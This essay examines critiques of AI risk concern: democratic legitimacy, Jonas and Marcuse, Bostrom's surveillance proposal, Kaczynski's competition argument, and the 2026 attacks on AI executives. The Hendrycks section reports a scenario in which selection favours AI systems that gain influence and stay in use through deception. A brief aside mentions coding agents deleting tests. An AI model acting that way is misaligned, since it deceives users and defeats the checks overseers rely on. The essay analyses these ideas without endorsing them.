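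AI risk arguments resemble Lovecraft's horror less than they seem to. Lovecraft's scholars suffer because they find out too much, while Yudkowsky and Soares complain that engineers know too little about the systems they are building. The team behind LessWrong would feel safer if it knew more. According to a comment under *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, the team says "shoggoth" as a reminder that its members don't fundamentally understand or trust the systems.

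The accusation has some basis, however, because Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed ban covers research into better AI algorithms as well as the building of machines, so it would stop people from learning some things. But a ban on experiments that make viruses more contagious would do the same, and a biologist can support one without being afraid of biology. Whether AI algorithms are dangerous enough to deserve similar treatment depends on evidence about AI rather than on Lovecraft's stories.

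The essay takes a better argument from the physicist David Deutsch. In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. The longer people keep drawing, the more likely they are to find one. Deutsch replies that every white ball reduces the number of black ones left in the urn. An asteroid killed the dinosaurs because they had no way of deflecting it, and humans have begun to develop one. Deutsch doesn't think ignorance is safe, because without clothes and heating, a winter night in Oxford, where he lives, could kill him.

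Deutsch is right that knowledge protects people, but the order in which they acquire it matters. A vaccine doesn't save a society that learned to make the virus ten years earlier. Someone who wants to solve alignment before building a superintelligence is asking for the protective knowledge to come first, and can agree with Deutsch about nearly everything else.

Human Progress concludes that anyone pessimistic about artificial intelligence should be pessimistic about intelligence in general. But people trust an intelligent doctor and fear an intelligent burglar because the two want different things. Bostrom believes intelligence is extraordinarily powerful, so he expects it to cure aging but also thinks it could kill everyone.

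### People as they are

Some critics of AI defend existing human life against improvement or replacement. At the symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo calls it a duty "to remain profoundly human". Vallor objects in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that talk of "superhuman" machines quietly erases what matters most about being human. Vox's reporter thinks that things only have value to someone, and that since people are valuable to themselves, a low score on some cosmic scale wouldn't matter.

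These critics are closer to nostalgia than Bostrom is. Ćirković accuses a similar writer, the poet Adam Kirsch, of treating present-day humanity as finished and decorating it with cherry-picked pieces of past culture, such as Shakespeare and Dostoyevsky. The same complaint would be fair against anyone who compares AI with only humanity's great writers. Vox's reporter shares some of this worry. She points out that people have always changed (even farming reshaped human jaws), and she wants a new humanism to help decide which changes to accept.

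Still, people who defend humanity as it is are comparing AI with something that exists. Ellul could leave slavery out of his picture of the past he admired because he had no experience of it. People know their own families, and they don't have to idealize them to want them to survive. Scheffler thinks that valuing something nearly always includes wanting it to last. This attitude is conservative in the ordinary sense of the word, but it doesn't require believing in a golden age.

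Kulveit thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, and that a later humanity might, after careful thought, choose to hand over to a successor. He objects to anyone making that choice now, when nobody understands consciousness well enough to know what would be lost and most people want their own children to inherit the world.

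## Who decides: the charge of being anti-democratic

Kulveit objects to handing the world over to AI partly because nobody has asked the people who would be replaced. People who want to stop AI development face the same question about consent. A worldwide ban would bind billions of people who have never heard the arguments for it, so its supporters need to explain what would give anyone the right to impose it. Jonas, Heidegger and Marcuse wrote things that make critics suspicious of the answer.

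### Tyranny as a warning

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas asked what kind of government could persuade rich societies to consume less for the sake of people not yet born. He doubted that voters would choose this sacrifice, and he considered what a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" might achieve. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) discusses the passages that alarm readers most. Jonas wanted people to change "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and he admired Marxism for encouraging frugality. He thought politicians might have to use Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good, and he imagined a "new Machiavelli" who would have to teach in secret.

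The political theorist Kerry Whiteside accuses Jonas of comparing real democracies with an idealized communist state. The actual Soviet Union was draining the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton while Jonas was writing. Dinneen answers that Jonas also examined the failings of actual communist governments. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* makes the broader charge that Jonas's ethics leads to a defense of total government control.

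Jonas replied in his 1987 speech accepting the Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels, a German peace prize. He complained that people had mistaken his warning about the "specter of tyranny" for a recommendation. He had meant that an extreme emergency leaves no time for democracy's slow procedures, so people must act before one arises. He hoped that experts from many fields would work together to educate the public until even reluctant people gave way to the pressure of opinion.

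Dinneen defends the passages in a similar way, as an example of Jonas's own advice to learn from fear. On this reading, Jonas describes a tyranny so that readers will cut back voluntarily and never need one. This is plausible, and makes the tyranny another conditional warning. The defense works less well for the noble lie, because a writer who might approve of deceiving the public gives readers a reason to doubt his reassurances. Jonas himself was undecided about the lie. He also wrote that the grim truth might inspire the many as well as the few, and called this the better hope.

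The charge is therefore partly fair. Jonas did not want a dictatorship, but his argument would make one acceptable if people acted too late.

### Heidegger and Marcuse

In the interview where he said that only a god can save us, Heidegger also said he was not convinced that democracy was the right political system for the technological age. The New York Review of Books reports that he liked to quote Homer's line that the rule of the many is not good, and that in 1974 he wrote to a friend that "democracy" was ruining Europe from below. He recommended no other system in the interview, but he did say that National Socialism had been moving toward a satisfactory relationship with technology and that its leaders had been too limited in their thinking to achieve it.

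Heidegger was hostile to democracy, but not because he thought experts understood a danger that voters did not. Marcuse came closer to such an argument in his 1965 essay "Repressive Tolerance". Democracies let people hear every side and then choose, which works only if people can judge for themselves. Marcuse argued that the mass media had already shaped their judgment. If a magazine printed a favorable and an unfavorable report on the FBI side by side, he thought, the favorable one would probably win because readers already admired the FBI.

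Marcuse concluded that restoring a real choice might require "apparently undemocratic means". These included denying freedom of speech and assembly to groups that promoted aggressive policies or racial discrimination, or that opposed extending social security or medical care. He called some of his own proposals "anti-democratic notions", according to the opinion site Merion West. He wanted everyone who had learned to think rationally and independently to decide what to tolerate, and called this a "democratic educational dictatorship of free men". He admitted that in existing societies these people would be few, and not necessarily elected representatives.

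Marcuse's defenders can cite the same essay. Marcuse wrote that democratic tolerance is always more humane than sacrificing the rights of living people for future generations, a line Jonas's critics could have quoted against him. He also argued that withdrawing tolerance from the Nazis early enough might have prevented Auschwitz. Ahonen (2024), in *Repressive Tolerance*, finds much value in Marcuse's account of the media, but objects that a self-appointed vanguard raises obvious problems of legitimacy and accountability. He prefers Popper's rule, under which a society may suppress intolerant movements if argument and public opinion cannot contain them. Unlike Marcuse's, this rule would protect opponents of public health insurance.

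Ahonen objects most strongly to Marcuse's defense of revolutionary violence, arguing that the US government of the 1960s had proper democratic backing. This somewhat overstates how democratic the country was, because many Black Southerners could not vote until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, the year Marcuse's essay appeared. But an excluded group's claim to a vote does not entitle a group of intellectuals to silence those who disagree with them.

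### A danger that few understand

Jonas and Marcuse both thought that the stakes were enormous and that most people could not or would not see what was wrong. Someone who believes this can easily conclude that those who do see may act without everyone else's consent, but that conclusion needs its own justification. A surgeon understands a tumor far better than the patient does and still has to ask permission to operate. The anti-democratic charge against Jonas and Marcuse carries over to an AI risk argument only if that argument also sets consent aside.

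People who warn about AI do often rely on expertise. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, responded within two weeks that the world must take the scientists' warnings seriously. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object that he made a divided field sound unanimous. They also argue that much of the disagreement about whether AI will transform society depends on nontechnical questions about whether something nonbiological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technology will keep advancing as it has. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement, has said that optimists and pessimists differ in temperament and that he is "mildly depressed".

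If they are right, historians and ordinary citizens have more to contribute than governments assume. They can help less with narrower questions, such as whether a coding agent will delete tests when it can, but a parliament can ask an engineer about those and then decide for itself what to do.

New Humanist warns that fear may make such deliberation seem like a luxury. It points out that neither Parliament nor Congress created the institutes that test AI models for the British and American governments, though they can so far only make recommendations. European legislators did vote for the EU's AI Act, but it has no expiry date that would force them to reconsider it. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others have called for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly". Swift action can be compatible with democracy. For example, a health inspector can close a restaurant immediately because elected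 legislators granted that power, and the owner can appeal.

### Surveillance and airstrikes

Bostrom made the best-known argument for exceptional measures in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. At present, no one can reliably stop every dangerous individual or state.

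He asks readers to imagine that physicists had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to do it, that would be 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80, so ordinary policing would not be nearly good enough.

Bostrom's most notorious remedy is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He did not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis was true or that anybody should build this system now. He warned that building a system capable of "turnkey totalitarianism" is dangerous even if nobody intends to use it, and suggested that the system should work only with the permission of several independent parties.

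These are serious qualifications, and unlike Jonas he did not propose lying to anyone. But his argument has the same weakness as Jonas's, because in both a large enough danger would justify nearly any amount of control. People who later regretted the tags would also have to organize against them while wearing them.

The AI risk argument does not require anything like this at present. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and a huge amount of electricity, so inspectors can watch a few factories and data centers and leave private homes alone. This could change, since better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also propose banning algorithm research, partly so that inspectors don't have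 to monitor smaller and smaller machines. A 2024 report on controlling computing power, which New Humanist quotes, warned that such control could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

Yudkowsky went further in a 2023 article for Time. He wanted governments to shut down large training runs everywhere and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even in a country that had not signed an international agreement on the shutdown. Voters in the countries that signed could elect leaders who supported this policy, but people in the country under attack would have no say. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor is a precedent, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it.

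Yudkowsky can reply that he is asking governments to make a treaty, which legislators could reject, and that he and Soares wrote a popular book to persuade the public. Someone who thought public consent was unnecessary would do neither. He can also point out that a country that builds a superintelligence does not ask its neighbors before putting their lives at risk. This is a good argument for giving the neighbors a say, but whether they may bomb the country depends on how likely the danger is, and justifying an airstrike takes much stronger evidence than justifying an inspection.

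### Whose catastrophe

In their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both study catastrophic risks, complained more generally that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that adds up the welfare of everybody who will ever live. Few people hold all these views, yet these views influence what the field counts as an existential catastrophe, and so which dangers look most urgent and which remedies look reasonable. Bostrom's definition, for example, includes permanent technological stagnation, but many people might vote for stagnation over universal surveillance.

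Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which future would be best, and to involve a much wider range of people in policy. Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that senior scholars had privately told the two of them that they feared losing funding if they criticized the movement's central figures. If that fear was common, agreement among the field's experts is weaker evidence than it looks.

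Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics, social institutions or the power of large technology companies. The review excluded books and blogs, where much of the debate about treaties takes place, so the field as a whole may give these subjects more attention than the sample suggests.

Cremer and Kemp's complaint has two good replies. First, the warning about AI does not depend on techno-utopian values. Second, involving more people does not automatically protect everyone, because future generations cannot vote. That problem led Jonas to consider tyranny. The complaint is most convincing when a proposed remedy would require large sacrifices from living people, who then have a strong claim to decide whether the remedy is worth it.

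### Asking the public

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is the clearest evidence against the charge. Its signatories, who include Hinton, Bengio and people from both American parties, want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Since both conditions must be met, the public and the scientists would each have a veto over lifting the ban. The statement leaves open how to measure buy-in and whether Americans could give it on behalf of everyone else.

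Most respondents in opinion polls so far have favored caution. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible. Gallup, which was not campaigning for a ban, asked 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI quickly with fewer rules. In that poll, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development.

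Neither result shows that the public supports Yudkowsky's treaty. A person can want proof of safety and still oppose airstrikes, and someone who supports "rules for data security" might be thinking of medical records. Fear of extinction is also less common than support for rules. New Humanist cites YouGov polls in which 17% of Britons ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction in 2023, up from 7% in 2022, and 39% of Americans were concerned in 2024 that AI might end the human race.

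Wording can greatly change poll results on AI regulation. New Humanist says that four in five Americans supported California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, but a poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28% support. The Chamber's question included a statement that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out orders from state bureaucrats. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill and were reacting to the description. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it after heavy lobbying.

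Legislation is a better test of consent than a poll, because representatives have to agree on a text and voters can vote them out over it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. Both expect voters to take part in the decision. But many people who dislike data centers are worried about electricity bills and jobs, so support for the bill would not necessarily show fear of a superintelligence.

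Other opponents of AI have gone to court. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. A judge who granted the request would be making an enormous decision that nobody had voted on, but elected legislators can change the laws the judge applies, and the companies can appeal. All these campaigns could fail, but they use ordinary democratic institutions, which Marcuse thought might be too corrupted to work.

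### Who controls the companies

The question of who elected the critics of AI also applies to the companies building it. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Fortune reported that its structure gives public shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote.

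The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing their control. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

This arrangement sensibly lets the founders ignore shareholders who want higher profits and might punish Anthropic for delaying a model. Giving shareholders more votes would not make the company democratic either, since people would have influence in proportion to their wealth. But the public has to trust that a few well-informed people mean well and will continue to, which is what critics disliked about Jonas's tyranny.

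A company cannot tax or imprison people as a government can, and its customers can leave, but leaving does not free them from the risk. If Amodei's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is right, that risk also falls on people who have never used Claude and have no vote at Anthropic. His proposed law on blocking dangerous models would give voters some indirect control. Until there is such a law, companies can continue AI development without the public's permission, even though stopping it would require that permission.

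### Voting on an AI's values

Even if a company can be trusted to build an AI system safely, someone has to choose the values the system is trained to follow. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate this choice from the technical problem of making the system follow those values. For example, a company that trains a system on people's ratings of its answers may have chosen both the raters and their instructions, so the method can be less democratic than it sounds.

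Philosophers disagree about which values are correct, and about whether there are correct answers at all, so companies cannot simply adopt the right ones. Supporters of democratic alignment want a political justification instead, in which a rule is legitimate because the people it affects had a say in it.

Some also argue that voting produces better rules, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives this argument a mathematical form. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two rules, a majority of 101 voters will pick it about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will pick it about 2% of the time. And if all 101 get their opinions from the same video, the majority is hardly more reliable than a single voter.

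Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could use the same theorem to defend its own votes. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which fits poorly with an argument for democracy that began with doubt about whether one exists.

Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in the argument that an AI system can illegitimately coerce people by imposing somebody else's values on them. This argument favors democracy only if an AI's values can coerce its users, the coercion is wrong, public participation would make it legitimate, and expert choice could not prevent it. Each claim is open to dispute. A user whose chatbot refuses to help write a satirical poem about religion can try another, but if every employer and government office relies on the same system, its refusals are much more like laws. They therefore want protection against monopolies and a mix of public participation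 and expert judgment. For instance, the public might list the considerations that matter, and experts might add any the public missed.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on impartiality. A model trained on it did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias. The experiment made public participation look practical, but Anthropic still decided whom to ask, how to turn their votes into training material and whether to use the result in a product. The participants were also all American, although a chatbot's rules apply to users in other countries too.

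## AI risk concern and anti-technology radicalism

Opponents of AI pessimists sometimes compare them to Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. Some of the pessimists' reasoning about competition is very close to his. But Kaczynski thought no legislature could fix what was wrong with modern technology, while people who ask a legislature to ban superintelligence accept that they might lose the vote.

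### Kaczynski's argument

In 1995 The Washington Post printed Kaczynski's manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", after he offered to stop killing people if a newspaper published it. He worked out one part of the argument, about competition, in a later book, *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). Together the two texts make five claims:

1. People need to pursue goals that take real effort and matter to their lives, and industrial society leaves them few.
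2. A complex industrial system has to regulate people closely in order to function, so reform cannot restore their freedom.
3. Nobody can separate the good parts of technology from the bad parts.
4. Organizations that compete for power must neglect long-term consequences or lose to rivals that do, and on a global scale this ends in disaster.
5. The larger the system grows, the worse its collapse will be, so people should bring it down soon.

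Kaczynski used the example of cars to show how freedom can shrink through choices that everyone welcomes. At first nobody had to own one. Then cities spread out to suit drivers, until many people could not walk to work, and driving brought licenses, insurance and traffic rules.

His example for the third claim was medicine. Modern hospitals can't exist without modern industry, because they depend on chemistry, computers and an economy rich enough to pay for both. He is right about hospitals, but it doesn't follow that every harmful technology has to stay. Governments took lead out of gasoline without giving up cars, and phased out ozone-depleting chemicals without giving up refrigerators. A follower of Kaczynski could reply that cheap substitutes were available. In that case, the obstacle to removing a harmful technology is the price of replacing it, which varies from case to case, and not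 the unity of the system.

Kaczynski's best argument is about competition. He imagined several small kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food and raise a bigger army, so it conquers any neighbor that saves its trees for the future. Soon only reckless kingdoms are left, and they all collapse when the land can no longer support them. Kaczynski called such competitors "self-propagating systems" and counted states and companies among them. He thought a world government would not help, because factions inside it would start competing in the same way.

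Ellul's *The Technological Society* delighted Kaczynski, who felt that somebody was saying what he had already been thinking. He took from it the idea that technology is a single system with its own requirements, so people cannot keep only the parts they like. The political theorist Sean Fleming has traced other parts of the manifesto to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. The argument about competing kingdoms owes more to Darwin than to any of these writers. Ellul is not responsible for Kaczynski's bombs. He argued in a 1969 book that Christians can never justify violence.

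Even Kaczynski's five claims do not include a call to send bombs to computer scientists. He wrote in the manifesto that the revolution might or might not be violent, and he explained the killings as a way to get the public's attention.

### The passage that Bill Joy read

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found a disturbing passage about intelligent machines in an early copy of a book by Ray Kurzweil. It describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones, until society is so complicated that switching them off would be suicide. Nobody deliberately hands power to the machines, and the machines do not seize it. In an alternative scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else.

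Joy thought the reasoning had some merit, then turned the page and found that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target.

Bill Joy quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which Wired published in April 2000. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous, but said this did not answer the argument. Joy was most afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious person could do enormous harm. He proposed "relinquishment", in which people would give up the most dangerous lines of research and inspectors would verify that they had, as they do for chemical weapons.

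Relinquishment requires people to give up the bad parts of technology and keep the rest, which Kaczynski said was impossible. So Joy did not accept Kaczynski's view, although he took his warning seriously. He was right to judge the passage separately from its author, since a murderer can notice a real danger.

### Fish farms and AI agents

In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described much the same trap as that of the forest kingdoms. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700.

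An owner who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra waste. This is true whatever the other owners do, so every owner has a reason to switch off, and once they all do, they are back to earning nothing. No owner wanted this, and none is especially wicked. Alexander thought that spare resources and physical limits had kept many competitions of this kind from reaching their worst outcome, and he feared that technology would remove those limits.

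Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied natural selection directly to AI in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). Selection needs only a population whose members differ, pass on some of their features, and spread at different rates. AI systems already meet these conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and keep those that customers prefer. Suppose one company lets an AI agent place orders without approval, while its competitor pays staff to check each order. If the unchecked agent saves more money than its mistakes cost, other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects many such rounds to favor systems that are good at gaining influence and staying in use, including by deception, even if those systems did not seek power at first.

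Selection doesn't always produce ruthless creatures, though. People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the gentle ones. If companies can detect every agent that deceives its users and retire it, competition will favor honest agents. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on what buyers reward and what they fail to notice, and researchers can investigate both.

| | Kaczynski | Alexander | Hendrycks |
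|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes | States, companies and other organizations | Anyone who can get ahead by sacrificing something people value | Companies and armies, and then the AI systems they use |
| Why restraint fails | Rivals conquer or replace those who hold back | Rivals outcompete those who hold back | Cautious companies lose to those that give AI more authority |
| What people lose | Freedom and dignity, then a livable planet | Whatever they value that doesn't help anyone compete | Control over the future |
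| Is other technology welcome? | No | Yes | Yes, if people stay in control |
| Remedy | Bring down industrial society | Build a superintelligence that shares human values and ends the competition | Design AI systems' motives carefully, limit what they can do, and build institutions for cooperation |

The three give almost the same account of why restraint fails. It is ordinary economic reasoning that fisheries experts use to explain overfishing, so a person can accept it without sympathizing with Kaczynski.

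Alexander and Kaczynski disagree about nearly everything else. Kaczynski objected to technology even when it works, while AI pessimists fear that it will go wrong. If engineers built a superintelligence that cured most diseases, did all the tedious work and always obeyed the people it served, Alexander's hope would have come true. Kaczynski would have thought it a nightmare because people, like well-fed pets, would have nothing important left to do for themselves.

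His remedy would also be a disaster by their standards. He admitted that many people would die if industry collapsed suddenly, because the world could not feed its population without it.

### The attacks of 2026

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterward. Federal prosecutors allege that he went to San Francisco to kill Altman and that he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

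He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain*. He pleaded not guilty on May 5. A judge later denied him bail, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public, but accepted that he may have been having a mental health episode.

*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped the suspect. The next month, a judge set his preliminary hearing for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026). His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. At an earlier hearing, she had told reporters that he used to advocate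 "peaceful measures to address the danger of AI" (Associated Press, 2026).

His known link to an AI risk group is online. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. After the attack, PauseAI banned him, and a moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped because investigators might need them. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that a similarly named group, Stop AI, also condemned the attack and denied that he had ever been a member.

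Two days later, police arrested two people after a shot was fired near Altman's home. OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with him. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reported that police had released both people and were still investigating, so there isn't enough evidence to call this a second attack on Altman.

In the Indianapolis case, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of city councilor Ron Gibson on April 6 while he and his eight-year-old son were at home. Neither was hurt. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". A city commission had approved a data center on April 1, with Gibson's support. City police were leading the investigation with the FBI's help, according to Good Morning America (2026). The note is good evidence that the attack was about data centers,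 but it contains nothing about human extinction, and a person could object to a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills.

On April 3, police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. In *War Against Technology*, an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Lubrano (2026) says that the suspect ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and wanted to destroy modern technological society. In June, Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) still described the terrorist plans as an allegation. Of the three cases, this one is closest to Kaczynski's ideas and furthest from those of people who want to align a superintelligence.

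Lubrano places all three in a longer history of anti-technology violence, most of it by anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. Many of them see technology as a "mega-machine" in which people are only cogs, a picture Ellul and Kaczynski would both have recognized. They attack infrastructure hoping to make the whole system fail. But their complaints often aren't about extinction. Anarchists who set fire to the site of an AI data center in France in November 2025 accused its owner of helping with surveillance and war. Another group, which cut off power to 45,000 homes in Berlin early in 2026, cited fossil fuels and AI's energy use.

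Lubrano found lone attackers and small cells choosing similar targets, but no coordinated campaign. He also says the violence is escalating, which is harder to establish because, as he points out, nobody has a complete database of the attacks. A run of frightening incidents in one month may be a coincidence or the start of a trend.

He cites a study that offers an explanation for the choice of targets. When someone loses a job or is denied benefits because of an algorithm, there may be no identifiable person who made the decision, so people direct their anger at an executive or a building they can see. This may explain some attacks. But if the prosecutors are right, it fits the San Francisco case poorly, because the suspect's document was about what AI executives might do to humanity, not anything an algorithm had done to him.

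### Who is responsible

Within days of the attack on Altman's home, several people blamed those who warn that AI could cause human extinction. NonZero Newsletter quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes against AI alarmism and had read some of the suspect's Discord posts. She saw "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that ideas like those of the "doomers" have consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and called the attack a logical outcome of it.

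*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) is the most careful version of this case. Abrams argues that people who expect the world to end may tolerate more risk and think ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She cites the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and to embrace violence. She also reports that, before the attack, the suspect told a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams blames the industry as well as activists. She quotes alarming statements by Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic, and wants companies to be open about the risks without stoking fear.

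The podcast and the document are good evidence that the suspect believed in the danger, but weaker evidence that the belief made him violent, especially if he was psychotic at the time. Abrams herself cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anybody, so apocalyptic belief alone is a poor predictor of violence. The blogger thezvi adds in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nobody knows whether PauseAI's rhetoric influenced the suspect or he joined the server because he was already afraid.

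Others think AI-related violence will come mainly from sources other than fear of extinction. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) describes how economic pain and a sense of inequality can lead to political violence. Thezvi expects that, over several years, most of the worry about AI-related violence will be unrelated to extinction. The shooting in Indianapolis fits both views better than the attack in San Francisco does.

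Even if warnings occasionally push an unstable person toward violence, it doesn't follow that people should stop warning. If a doctor discovers that a factory is poisoning a town, publishing the discovery might lead somebody to attack the owner. The doctor should word it carefully but still publish it, because the town needs to know. Altman seems to accept something like this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called much of the criticism of his industry sincere and "quite valid", and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

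Thezvi suggests that people who believe a superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, as a claim about cause and effect, but should not call AI developers murderers or say that the companies brought an attack on themselves. The distinction is useful because a conditional warning identifies an outcome to prevent, whereas calling developers murderers encourages people to hate them. Andreessen broke the same rule when he argued against delaying AI by likening delay to murder.

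PauseAI argues that a peaceful movement makes violence less likely, because frightened people who have no lawful way to act may act alone. This is plausible, since groups can calm people down as well as stir them up. But the suspect was on PauseAI's server for about two years, so if the charges are true, contact with a peaceful movement was not enough to stop him. One case can't show whether such movements prevent more violence than they provoke.

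### Whether the argument calls for violence

A more philosophical accusation is that people who expect AI to kill everyone have no principled reason to condemn attacks on its builders. When these pessimists point out that violence doesn't work, critics infer that they would approve of it if it did. Other critics start from the same idea and call the pessimists insincere, since anyone who truly believed the warning would be violent. Thezvi collects examples of both criticisms and notes that pessimists are called dangerous if they support violence and frauds if they oppose it.

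He replies that people discuss the attacks' ineffectiveness because it needs explaining, while nearly everyone already agrees that the attacks are immoral. He condemns violence on both grounds and says it would be wrong even if it worked. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, didn't mention effectiveness when he called the attack "utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Soares, whom thezvi quotes, replied, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." That is correct, but it is an argument about strategy, so a critic can still ask whether violence would be justified if it worked.

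The AI risk argument does not entail violence. Its premises are claims about machines, and justifying an attack on a person would require three more: that the attack would make a catastrophe less likely, that no peaceful action could do as much, and that a private individual may kill based on his own forecast.

Claims that usually accompany concern about AI risk weaken the case for violence. If competition drives AI development, killing an executive won't stop it, because someone else will take the job and the company's rivals will carry on. Blaming competition also gives no one a reason to attack the people caught in it. In Scott Alexander's example of fish farms polluting a shared lake, the owners solve the problem by making an agreement that each can trust the others to keep. Attacks make governments and companies less willing to trust the people asking for such an agreement on AI.

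Kaczynski ruled out peaceful action by holding that reform was impossible. An AI pessimist who insists that governments will never act comes closer to his position than one who only gives a high P(doom), because the latter can still see a reason to write to a legislator. This is a good reason to be careful about expressing hopelessness, though Yudkowsky's 2022 post shows that a person can have almost no hope and still look for lawful things to do.

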